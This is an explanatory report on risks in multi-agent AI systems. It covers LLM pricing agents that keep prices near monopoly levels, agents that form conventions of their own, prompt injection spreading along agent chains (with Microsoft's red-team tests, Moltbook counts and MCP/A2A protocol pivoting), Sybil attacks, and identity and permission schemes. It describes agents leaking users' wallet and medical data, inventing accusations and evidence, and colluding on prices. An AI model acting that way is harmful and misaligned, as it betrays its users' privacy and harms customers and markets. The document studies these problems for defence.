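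The team tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each, and neither set would look suspicious to a manager. The first repeated that profit was the goal, while the second mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, the point at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. Prices were higher under the first set, with profits close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn.

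The demand formula in the experiment shows why high prices can last. If both firms charge the monopoly price, each earns about 33.8 per round. A firm that undercuts the other can earn about 41.0, but only until the other responds. If both then fall back to the competitive price, each earns 22.3. Undercutting thus gains 7.2 once and loses 11.5 in every later round. A firm that values next round's profit at a fraction *d* of this round's does better to keep the price high if

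*d* ≥ (41.0 − 33.8)/(41.0 − 22.3) ≈ 0.39

Even a fairly impatient firm meets that condition, provided it expects a lasting price war.

The agents seemed to respond to the risk of price wars. Fish and colleagues reset some runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the agent then set substantially higher prices. But only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned price wars, so concern about them probably explains only part of the behaviour.

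The effect persists in newer models. In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

The team also tested auctions. Two bidders valued an item equally, and the winner paid its own bid, so competition should have pushed both bids up to the full value. Agents kept an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when their instructions stressed that low bids cost less, but only 0.6% when the instructions stressed that high bids win. If operator B auctioned steady video this way, its income could depend on how the bidders' instructions were worded.

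### Objections and tests from 2026

The main experiment used identical agents, but real competitors are rarely identical. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with agents that were based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and differed in several ways.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
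| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices than the other | 7% |
| One language-model agent, one older learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A short-sighted agent weakens the coordination because it gives little weight to a future price war. An agent with poor data also weakens it because it can't tell when the other agent has cut its price. But a difference in model size hardly mattered, since the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. The rise with three sellers is surprising, though a third competitor also lowers the competitive price, which leaves more room for prices above it.

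When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, prices barely changed. This can be reconciled with the result on patience if the instruction made the agents only slightly impatient, leaving them well above the threshold of 0.39, while the short-sighted agents in the newer study fell below it.

These results are somewhat reassuring about markets with many varied sellers, but less so about mobile networks, where a customer may have only three or four operators to choose from. None of the pairings in the table includes language models from two different developers, so it remains unclear how much variety different providers would add.

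Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most older learning programs end up setting prices close to cost there, although those that learn only from their own profits can take millions of rounds to do so. Language-model agents set up much like those of Fish and colleagues kept prices high even in this market.

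Prices moved towards the competitive level when two agents with a different setup competed. These agents received a summary of their own past profits and issued a set of price probabilities every 25 rounds, instead of reading the full price history and naming one price each round. The setups differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which change matters most.

A third pattern could appear when an agent with the full price history competed with one that worked from summaries and couldn't see its rival's prices. The full-history agent set a high price, and the other learned to sell just below it. The full-history agent sometimes cut its price briefly to win customers, then raised it again. Both agents could keep their prices above cost without ever charging a stable price. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause.

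Researchers also disagree about what to call high prices that learning programs produce without human design. Fish and colleagues call any such pricing "algorithmic collusion", while Bichler and colleagues avoid the term because collusion has a specific meaning in law. The distinction makes little difference to customers, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether anyone has broken a rule.

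All of these markets are simulations with a handful of sellers and no newcomers. Keppo and colleagues point out that companies started using language models for pricing too recently to have produced much public data. The evidence from real markets concerns older software.

### Conventions that form through repeated contact

Agents can also develop shared habits that nobody wrote into their instructions. Ashery and colleagues studied this with a naming game. They formed groups of 24 agents, each group built on one of four language models. Agents were repeatedly paired at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five games but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group, and it earned no points for group-wide agreement.

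With three of the four models, the whole group used the same name by about the fifteenth round. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement at a similar speed.

Some names won more often than others. The order of the list could not be the reason, because the team shuffled it for every agent in every game. The team also tested whether agents preferred certain names from the start by checking their first choices, made before they had any history. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference among the ten names, yet their groups still favoured certain ones.

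Further tests with only two names, M and Q, suggest how this happens. An agent nearly always repeated a name that had just worked and switched after a failure. A bias toward M appeared by the third game. After two failed games, agents with one history chose M 85% of the time, while agents with the same history but with M and Q swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this added up over many games. An engineer who tested a single agent without any history would not have found the bias.

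Once a group had a convention, the group kept it indefinitely unless someone intervened. The team then added agents that always used the other name. If there were enough of them, the whole group switched. Overturning a naturally favoured convention took more of these agents.

These models are now old, and all the agents in a group ran on the same model. The game also gave quick, clear feedback. Agents from A and B might work out a common meaning for "deadline" through repeated dealings, which would help both companies. But in the video consultation, B's agent reported success and received no sign that the picture had broken up. Without a signal that they had misunderstood each other, the two agents would have no reason to change their behavior.

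Preventing this kind of coordination can also do harm. Darius and colleagues describe experiments in which agents that couldn't communicate often blocked each other in a narrow passage, or chased each other instead of splitting up to cover a large area. In another study they cite, agents in a power grid learned when a message was worth sending, and sent 30 to 40% fewer messages while the voltage stayed at least as stable. But agents that communicate may develop signals that people can't read, which makes faults and deception harder to detect.

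An unrecorded convention is also fragile. If A updates its assistant, the new version may not behave in the ways B's agent relies on. If calls between the two then started to fail, neither company would find the reason in its documentation.

### Abilities that no single agent has

Reid and colleagues worry, among other things, that a population of agents could acquire abilities that no member has and no principal approved. In a weak sense this already happens, because agents can together keep a market's prices high or form a convention, which none of them could do alone.

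The stronger claim is that a group could solve problems that no member could solve alone. To support this claim, researchers would have to compare the group with one agent that has the same total computing time, tools and information. Otherwise, the group might succeed only because it makes more attempts. The price and naming experiments didn't test the claim. Darius and colleagues cite a study in which the behaviour of a group of language models could not be predicted by adding up its members' results, but a group can behave differently without being more capable.

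A simpler way for agents to gain new abilities is to combine their permissions. A's assistant can see the patient's calendar but can't change radio settings, while B's agent can change the settings but can't see the calendar. By exchanging requests, they could move consultations to quiet hours and reserve capacity for them, which patients would probably welcome. But the same requests could also let B work out, without patients' consent, which of its customers see a doctor regularly.

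## How errors and malicious instructions spread between agents

Agents that pass requests to one another also pass on mistakes. An outsider who gets an instruction into one agent's input may be able to use those requests to reach agents at other companies.

### An error and an instruction in the same chain

Suppose the clinic has its own agent, which reads the day's appointments and sends a message to company A's assistant. The assistant then asks operator B's call-quality agent for steady video. Each agent works from what the previous one wrote.

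The clinic's agent could make an ordinary error, such as reading a UTC time as local time. It could also find instructions that a stranger typed into the clinic's booking form for any agent that reads them. Hiding instructions in content an agent reads is called prompt injection, and the attack succeeds if the agent follows them.

| Step | Ordinary error | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's agent reads | 14:00 UTC, which is 3:00 local time | A comment with a hidden request |
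| The clinic's agent writes | "The appointment is at 2:00" | The request, reworded as part of a routine message |
| A's assistant acts | Saves 2:00 in the calendar and asks B for video then | Looks up the patient's details and sends them |
| The next agent receives | A valid request for the wrong hour | A request from an assistant it already knows |

An error spreads only to agents that receive the work containing it. A malicious instruction can also specify whom each agent should contact next, so it can reach agents that have nothing to do with the appointment.

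Copying makes an error harder to spot. The wrong time soon appears in both the patient's calendar and B's task record, and an agent that compares them will find that they agree, because both came from the clinic's message. Reid and colleagues note that mistakes surface quickly in programming, where software can check the output, but compound in long plans that have nothing to check against. If each of five agents has a 2% chance of introducing an error and none of them catches any, the final result is wrong about 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵).

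A's assistant has some reason to trust the clinic's agent more than an unknown web page, because the agent has logged in and its earlier messages were correct. But logging in shows only who sent a message, and the hidden request came from someone else. The assistant also can't ignore every instruction from another agent, as it could with a web page, because agents message each other to ask for tasks to be done.

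The protocols do little to correct this. According to *TrustShiftProbe* (2026), programs that use the tool protocol MCP feed a server's replies to the language model as trusted input by default. The paper suggests that a series of harmless replies could build up trust that an attacker later exploits. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) adds that an MCP server could send prompts to the client's language model and receive its answers. *A2ABreak* (2026) points out that an agent that hands work to another over A2A cannot verify what the other does with the data it receives.

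### A simple model of spread

Whether an instruction spreads depends on how many new cases each case causes. Let *c* be the number of agents that an affected agent contacts, and *p* the chance that each of them follows the instruction and passes it on. Then

*R* = *c* × *p*

With 10 contacts and a 15% chance of transmission per contact, *R* is 1.5 and the number of cases grows. After ten rounds, an outbreak that began with one case has reached an average total of about 171. With an 8% chance, *R* is 0.8 and the outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, including the first.

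If each compromised agent contacts 10 others, an outbreak tends to grow when each contact has more than a 10% chance of being compromised. A filter that stops half of the messages would cut a 15% chance to 7.5%, so the outbreak would tend to shrink, although the filter wouldn't protect the first few victims. Even without a filter, when each compromised agent compromises an average of 1.5 others (*R* = 1.5), about 37% of outbreaks that start from a single agent die out by chance.

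The model treats all agents alike, but real networks have hubs. Suppose nine in ten agents have 5 contacts and one in ten has 55. The average is still 10, but a message is far more likely to reach the well-connected agents. An agent that receives it has 32.5 contacts on average, so even an 8% chance of passing it to each contact gives an *R* of 2.6.

The model also leaves out memory. An agent that saves an instruction can pass it on days later, after someone has deleted the original message. Agents built on the same language model are likely to fall for the same wording, so *p* might be close to 100% for one provider's agents and close to zero for another's. A provider can also lower *p* for every copy of its agent with a single update. Growth slows once many agents have the instruction, because more of their contacts have already seen it.

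### Microsoft's attacks on its own platform

The most detailed test of spread between agents comes from Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026). The team attacked a live internal platform with more than 100 language-model agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. A timer activated each one every few minutes, and they could post in a forum, send direct messages, trade and schedule meetings. They already had weeks of conversations on the platform before the test. The platform made agents wait 30 minutes between posts, limited their use of tools, and restricted agents with low reputation scores.

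In one attack, the team sent a single message to one agent in a group of six. The message was disguised as a game and instructed the agent to share private data about its user's wallet and forward the message to another agent of its choice. All six agents complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The attack used more than 100 language-model calls, at the expense of the agents' users.

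Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so *R* could not exceed 1 and the message moved along a chain instead of multiplying. The test shows that *p* can be very high in a small group, but not how fast a message would spread if each agent forwarded it to several others.

False claims spread too. The team manipulated one agent into posting an invented accusation against another and got a few more agents to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents made up further evidence. The agent that posted the accusation wrote 108 of the comments. One agent objected to the thread and got more downvotes than upvotes. The 30-minute wait evidently did little to slow the discussion, which took place in comments.

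Another attack used one agent to get private information from a second. The attacker gave the first agent a made-up role helping the second settle in, and asked it to report back. The first agent wrote its own friendly questions, which contained no trace of the attacker. Over five messages, the second agent revealed its user's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. The attacker never contacted the second agent, and the first agent's user didn't know about the exchange.

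Checking with other agents didn't always help. The team also ran three fake agents that vouched for one another's story, and many agents accepted this as confirmation. One added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Others refused, including one that replied that several agents agreeing did not count as a credential.

Some resistance to attacks also spread between agents. One agent wrote a statement of privacy principles that became a top post, and other agents later used its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. The platform had no comparison group without the statement, so it is unclear how much of the change the statement caused.

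These are case studies, and Microsoft Research gives no overall success rates. The models are no longer the newest, and the platform was a sandbox within one company. Agents from different providers might be less alike, so the same trick might work on fewer of them. But no single company would have the full message history that the team used to trace these attacks.

Shapira and colleagues, by contrast, failed to get an agent to broadcast malicious instructions to others. They disguised the instructions as encoded text, images, configuration changes and marks of authority, and the agent refused every time. However, they tested only one agent, and their attempts looked like attacks. The requests that worked at Microsoft looked more like games and favours, so agents that recognise hostile text may still pass on a polite request.

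### What the Moltbook counts measure

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, analysed 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the platform's first 72 hours. They counted 506 posts (2.6%) with instructions aimed at agents. One account made 60 of them, nearly all duplicates.

The 506 posts are attempted injections. Riegler and Gautam did not measure how many agents obeyed them, and they don't explain how they identified the posts. Only 8,827 accounts posted in their sample. They speculate that the silent majority of the platform's 1.5 million registered agents could be a dormant network that injections might activate, but they offer no evidence about what those agents could do.

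Other counts of prompt injections differ widely. Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, classed 10.07% of 137,014 items as injections and reported 18.85% for an earlier set of 47,735. He attributes the difference to when he collected the data and to one agent. But he counted 4,209 injections in the earlier set, which is 8.8%, so the higher rate is doubtful.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied nine days of activity and found that social engineering, or manipulation through persuasion, made up 31.9% of attacks and prompt injection 3.7%. These figures cover attacks that people and agents tried, and don't show which ones worked. Hostile posts got six times as much engagement as ordinary ones, but engagement includes any warnings that agents posted in reply.

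The security firm Zenity Labs found some direct evidence of spread between independently run agents on Moltbook. It placed links in its own posts and recorded requests from agents that followed them. The firm also reported that agents repeated and reworded its content without further effort from the firm. Opening a link, however, is a much smaller failure than giving away a password. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes more serious attempts to get agents to transfer cryptocurrency. The firm did not verify that any succeeded, and some agents posted warnings under the malicious posts.

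It is also unclear how much of the activity came from agents. In *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* (2026), published by the security company Tenable, an employee describes joining the site disguised as a bot. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people bypassed the site's checks to run large spam and injection campaigns. Even real agents followed files in which owners set out the agents' beliefs and posting habits. Riegler says in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that people had instructed the most manipulative accounts to behave that way.

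Moltbook is therefore good evidence that agents in an open setting will meet many malicious instructions, but much weaker evidence that agents attack each other on their own initiative or that such attacks usually work.

### Reports of infection through MCP

In October, Antipov (2026) reported in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* that AI agents had learned to infect one another through trusted MCP connections. The article covers work by the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who describes chains in which one component receives a malicious instruction and passes it on as an ordinary request. The next component may check the request less strictly because it comes from inside the system.

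Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting", a term introduced in the May 2026 preprint *Protocol Pivoting*. The preprint describes three scenarios. An attacker could use MCP to gain powers available only through A2A, use A2A to gain powers available through MCP, or plant text in one protocol that influences an agent's behaviour in the other. These attacks are possible because designers planned each protocol's security as if that protocol would be used alone.

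Antipov also describes two software flaws. The more serious was in Google's MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to data and other services. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) confirms the flaw, credits Mohiuddin with finding it, and rates its severity 8 out of 10. The Toolbox followed web redirects without checking where they led, so a crafted request could make it contact a company's internal systems. Antipov reports that version 1.5.0 fixed this. The second flaw, in a tool from the security company Rapid7, scored only 2.7. The article quotes no reply from either company.

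Google's record describes a familiar type of web flaw in one program and doesn't mention agents infecting each other, so it doesn't support the headline. It does list a malicious prompt as one way to trigger the flaw, so the flaw could be one link in a chain like Mohiuddin's. When Google published the record in July, neither Google nor the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that anyone had exploited the flaw.

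The underlying concern is still reasonable. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) finds that studies of A2A's specification, including *Protocol Pivoting*, expose weaknesses in trust but don't show a complete attack. It also cites an experiment in which an outside agent got an internal MCP tool to perform sensitive operations without breaking any protocol rule. Its own team built a full attack chain that plants an instruction, sends commands and extracts data.

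The companies that connect the agents bear most of the responsibility for preventing such chains. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July revision of MCP moved security enforcement from the protocol to developers and the systems they run.

### Defences and their costs

Both Microsoft Research and Antipov recommend that agents treat messages from other agents as untrusted. In the strictest version, A's assistant would take facts from the clinic's message but instructions only from the patient. B's agent can't be that strict, because its job includes acting on requests. It could accept only a time, a duration and a quality level in fixed fields, which would leave no room for a hidden instruction. But then it couldn't handle an unusual request, and it would still accept a wrong time.

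Narrow permissions limit the damage when an agent obeys a malicious instruction. The chain at Microsoft needed access to private data, a directory of other agents and the ability to message them. Removing the data access would have left nothing to steal, and removing messaging would have stopped the instruction from spreading, but either change would also make an assistant less useful. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general trade-off, in which every added tool, data source or form of memory gives attackers another way in.

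Provenance tracking records where each piece of content came from and keeps that record attached as agents pass the content on. The clinic's agent would mark its message as containing text from a public form, and A's assistant would refuse to release patient data in response to anything with that mark. Provenance also helps with ordinary errors. If the calendar entry and B's record both trace back to the clinic's message, they count as one source instead of two.

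Language models rewrite what they read, so software can't reliably tell which input led to which sentence. A cautious system therefore has to mark everything the clinic's agent writes after it has read the form. Before long, most messages carry the mark and the rule blocks legitimate work. The marks also have to be preserved when messages pass between companies and protocols. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) calls for any software that links protocols to carry over identity, permitted abilities and provenance together. Even then, A has to trust that the clinic applied its marks correctly.

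Digital signatures address a different weakness, which is that an attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description or alter its code. A signature lets an agent detect changes made since the developer signed the tool. *TrustShiftProbe* reports that MCP's open-source supply chain has no such guarantee built in. But a signature wouldn't stop the clinic's genuine tool from returning the stranger's comment, and a dishonest developer can sign a harmful tool.

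Isolation separates the agents or components that read outside content from those that can act on it. Platforms can also quarantine suspicious messages and limit how many times agents can forward a message. If *R* is 1.5 and messages stop after three hops, an outbreak averages about 8 cases instead of growing indefinitely. The limit also stops any legitimate job that needs a fourth hop, and it works only if agents carry the count forward. The intermediary at Microsoft wrote a new message, which would have reset the count to zero.

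At Microsoft, the cap on actions stopped the circulating message only after all six agents had disclosed their data. The team proposed other safeguards but did not test them, and it calls for controlled benchmarks to do so. Kim and colleagues searched papers and other documents up to October 2025 and found 60 methods for defending agents, but most earlier research had focused on particular attacks or single components.

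Companies can combine defences, but these help less when they fail on the same messages. Two filters that each stop half of all malicious messages would cut a 15% chance of spread to 3.75% if their mistakes were independent. If both filters use the same language model, their mistakes will tend to overlap, and the second may add little protection.

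## Establishing who an agent is and who answers for it

When a request for steady video reaches operator B's agent with a valid login, B knows which account sent it. Before acting on it, B may need answers to four questions:

1. Which software is acting?
2. For whom is it acting?
3. What has that person or company permitted?
4. Who is responsible for the result?

In the video consultation, the software is company A's assistant and the principal is the patient, who may have permitted twenty minutes of video but not a new monthly plan. If the call fails, the responsible party could be A, B or a company that neither of them dealt with. Each of these facts needs its own evidence, because A's genuine assistant can exceed its permission, for example after reading a stranger's hidden instruction, and an impostor can present a stolen permission.

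### Identifiers and certificates

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that training agents to behave well won't settle such questions. It proposes agent infrastructure, shared systems outside the agents that shape how they deal with others. Work on the agent itself is like driver training, and agent infrastructure is like traffic lights and speed cameras.

Three parts of their proposal concern attribution. Identity binding verifies a legal identity, such as a person's or a company's, and links it to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a licence plate to a driver. Certification lets someone make, check and withdraw claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or what data it collects. An agent ID holds this information for one agent instance, a running copy with its own user, history and tools. This matters because thousands of patients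 may use the same assistant, and B would want to block a misbehaving copy without blocking the rest.

The identity bound to an agent can stay private. A third party could hold the patient's name and release it only for legal action, or confirm to B only that the agent is bound to a real person. Even when an agent is bound to one person, others may share responsibility for what it does. If an employee's agent makes a mistake, the employee, the manager who reviewed its work and the employer may each bear some of the blame.

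All of this depends on adoption, since an agent ID is useless to a company that can't recognise it. Chan and colleagues found that users already logged in to many services, but agents had no comparable system for dealing with each other. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed identity standards among the gaps.

### Signed web requests

Programs traditionally identify themselves to websites with a user-agent string, a line of text in each request that names the browser or bot. Any program can write any name there, so a dishonest agent can pose as an ordinary browser.

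Signed requests make a false name much harder to use. A keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own web domain. The assistant uses the private key to sign parts of each request, such as the destination, the time and an expiry time. The clinic's server fetches the public key and checks the signature. Only someone with A's private key could have produced a valid signature, and any change to the signed parts makes the check fail. An attacker who copies the whole request could still resend it before it expires, unless the server keeps a record of the requests it has already accepted. The IETF's 2024 standard for HTTP message signatures defines the general method, and a newer proposal, Web Bot Auth, applies it to crawlers and agents.

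A valid signature identifies the holder of the key, which is usually the provider. It doesn't identify the patient, show what the patient permitted, or reveal whether A changed the assistant's model last night.

### Permission that narrows at each step

Suppose A's assistant passes the arrangements to a scheduling agent run by another company, D, and that agent then deals with B. If the assistant handed over the patient's password, D's agent could do anything the patient can. Each agent should instead give the next one fewer permissions than it has.

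Macaroons, a kind of digital token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, show how this can work. B issues a token that allows its holder to order connection services for the patient's phone line. B has a secret key *k* and computes a code *s*₀ from it with a one-way function *H*, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse:

*s*₀ = *H*(*k*, "order services for this line")

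The patient gives the token to A's assistant, which adds a limit before passing it on, and D's agent adds another:

*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "today, at most 60 cents")

*s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, "steady video, 3:00 to 3:20")

D's agent sends B the three pieces of text and *s*₂. B knows *k*, so it can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches *s*₂. D's agent can add limits, but it can't remove the 60-cent cap, because that would require *s*₀ and it received only *s*₁. A and D can each narrow the token without asking B's permission.

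| Party | What it must prove | What its log records |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Control of the phone line and consent to the spending | Often nothing beyond an approval on the phone |
| A's assistant | That it is A's software and has the patient's permission | The patient's instruction and the request to D |
| D's scheduling agent | That the permission came through A and covers the request | A's request and the order to B |
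| B's agent | That it can make commitments for B | The token, its decision and the radio changes |

A chain that narrows permission can also limit the information passed along with it. B doesn't need to know that the call is with a doctor, and D needs the time of the call but not the patient's medical history.

OAuth, which is more widely used, works differently. Its 2020 token-exchange standard lets a service issue a new token that names the user, the current agent and any earlier agents. The recipient must base its access decision on the user and the current agent, and treat the earlier agents as information only. B could therefore see that the request passed through A, but under the standard it couldn't refuse the request for that reason.

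Neither method can verify that a permitted action is what the patient wanted. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant order 60 cents' worth of unnecessary video, the order will pass every check.

### Revocation

The patient may change their mind at 2:55. Deleting the token from A's assistant isn't enough, because D's agent has a copy. B can add the token to a list of cancelled tokens and check the list before each action, which works well here because B issued the token. If A had issued it, B would have to ask A each time. A would then learn where the patient uses the assistant, and B couldn't check the token while A's servers were down.

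Short-lived tokens remove the need for these checks. If a token expires after five minutes, D's agent can misuse it for at most five minutes after the patient withdraws permission. But the agent must then renew the token several times during a twenty-minute call, and a failed renewal could interrupt a consultation the patient still wants.

Revocation also stops only future actions. B has to process a separate cancellation if it has already reserved the capacity, and revocation can't take back the appointment time D has already received.

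### Credentials for agent payments

Payment companies have built narrower versions of these tools. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses signed requests to show a shop that an approved agent is browsing or paying. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives registered agents a token to use in place of the card number.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, adds a signed record of the customer's wishes, called a mandate. Customers can sign the exact basket and price if they are present, or sign limits in advance if they are not. The agent that spent $900 on a phone despite its user's $500 limit would have failed a check against a signed limit, provided the software treated that limit as binding.

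A mandate is useful evidence in a dispute because it separates what the customer approved from what the agent did. A vague mandate is weaker evidence, because a request such as "a comfortable chair under $200" covers many chairs the customer would return. Card payments also have established rules for refunds and disputed charges, while requests to change a radio setting don't.

### Three honest logs and no clear cause

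Suppose the consultation runs late and the picture breaks up at about 3:08. The three companies find these entries:

| Log | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| D | 3:08:00 | Asked B to extend the reservation to 3:30 |
| B | 3:08:01 | Replaced the old reservation with a longer one |
| A | 3:08:02 | Picture broke up |

B's replacement looks like the cause, since it may have briefly left the call without reserved capacity. But if each company's clock can be wrong by two seconds, the picture may have failed before the replacement. In that case, the cause could be company C's servers, which run the assistant's model. Nobody has collected the log from those servers.

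Better clocks would establish the order of events but not the cause. Suppose B's change came first. B's agent did what D's agent asked, D's agent had heard from A's assistant that the doctor was running late, and the assistant was carrying out the patient's wish to continue. If any one of these steps had been missing, the interruption might not have happened. It might also have happened anyway, because the cell was filling up. Engineers would have to work out what would have happened without the change, which no log records. They could replay the afternoon on a digital twin, if the twin is accurate enough. Deciding who was at fault also requires knowing what each company had promised.

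Shared logging can still help. The companies can attach one ID to the request and keep it at every step, so that investigators can match log entries. Each recipient can also sign a receipt, so D can't later deny receiving the 60-cent limit. To protect business secrets and the patient's privacy, each company can keep its own log and deposit only a digital fingerprint of it with a third party. In a dispute, the fingerprint shows whether anyone has altered the log since it was deposited, but not whether the log was complete or correct at that point.

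### One party posing as many agents

Creating another agent costs almost nothing, so one party can pose as hundreds in what is called a Sybil attack. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason for identity binding. The three fake agents that vouched for one another in Microsoft's test were a small example. An attacker can also use extra identities to get around per-client quotas.

Extra identities can even defeat an auction designed to make honest bidding the best strategy. In the earlier VCG auction of two radio sites, the ambulance won both because its agent valued the pair at 3, while a second agent valued either site at only 2. If the second agent's owner instead enters two agents under different names, each bidding 3 for one site, together they outbid the ambulance, 6 to 3. For each fake bidder, the others get a total value of 3 with or without it, so its VCG payment is zero. The owner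 gets both sites free and uses only one, while the ambulance has no link. VCG guarantees that honest bidding is the best strategy only if each bidder has one identity.

Reputation systems face the same weakness over time. Suppose an agent in good standing earns an extra *m* on each deal. A new identity costs *f*, and a newcomer needs *n* deals to reach good standing. An agent that cheats once, gains *g* and then has to start again under a new name comes out ahead if

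*g* > *f* + *nm*

Suppose good standing is worth 5 cents a call and takes 100 calls to earn. An agent that cheats and starts over under a new identity loses $5, even if the identity is free, so cheating pays only when the gain exceeds $5. If newcomers get full trust from their first call, cheating always pays. An agent that can cheat many customers before anyone notices has a much larger *g*. Fake agents can also rate each other to earn good standing sooner, so ratings should count only when they come from parties that are hard to fake.

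Raising *f* or *n* deters cheats but puts the same burden on honest newcomers. A registration fee is harder on a two-person startup than on a large company that can spread it over millions of users. An agent can also keep its reputation after its behaviour changes, because its provider can replace the model behind a trusted name.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A user's permission doesn't guarantee that a platform will accept the agent. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user.

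Amazon (2025) wrote to Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms. Amazon says it detected Perplexity's Comet browser there in August 2025. Perplexity had chosen not to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon see when Comet's assistant was active and block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the assistant.

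Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without Apple being considered a visitor to the shop. MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Perplexity also argued that account holders had authorised the agent to use their information. Perplexity publicly accused Amazon of caring more about showing people advertisements (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

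Amazon replied that Safari passively displays pages, whereas the assistant navigates the store by itself under direction from Perplexity's servers, so the assistant's actions were Perplexity's. Amazon also claimed that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method and created security risks.

A district court found the case close but granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, a temporary ban while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction on August 4. Judge Smith's (2026) opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* depends on who "accessed" Amazon's computers under the federal anti-hacking law. Perplexity's assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity and receives instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user was accessing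 Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. It added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and it found Amazon's evidence of harm weak.

The ruling decides who was acting only for the purposes of two computer-crime laws and on these facts. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as for causing damage, and whether more control over the assistant would change the result. Amazon can still set terms of service for its users.

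On September 10, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

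Amazon also blocked Meta's assistant Muse that week. Amazon told customers in a popup that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" breached terms they had accepted. It complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords.

Each copy of Muse runs on a virtual machine within Meta's infrastructure, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (Deutscher, 2026). This difference from Comet could matter in court, because if the machine contacts Amazon directly, Meta can't argue, as Perplexity did, that only the user's own computer visited the store. Company A could face the same difficulty if its assistant runs in the cloud.

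### Privacy, small providers and gatekeepers

The case for identifying agents is strongest when they can spend money or change a network. No one can cut off a misbehaving agent, or warn its principal, without some way to recognise it. Amazon makes a similar point about shopping agents, comparing them to food-delivery apps that need a restaurant's consent. The comparison is weaker when the agent uses a customer's existing account, because the customer already has permission to shop there.

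Identification can expose people who have done nothing wrong. If every request carries a permanent ID, the clinic, B and a shop could combine their records of one patient. Providers can limit this by giving the patient a different identifier at each company and letting a trusted party link them after serious harm, but that party then holds a very sensitive list. A credential that proves only that its holder is a real person reveals less and still makes it harder to create fake identities in bulk, although people can sell or lend it.

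Some useful work also depends on not identifying oneself. A researcher who checks whether a shop charges people different prices may get misleading results if the shop recognises the research tool. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief, filed with the American Civil Liberties Union, warning that Amazon's reading of computer-crime law would discourage public-interest journalism and research.

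Signing requests is technically easy for small providers, since anyone with a web domain can publish a key. But a site may admit only agents from a short list of approved companies, and a valid signature won't get an unknown startup onto that list. Independent certification could help if sites accepted it, though the tests and fees would again burden the smallest firms most.

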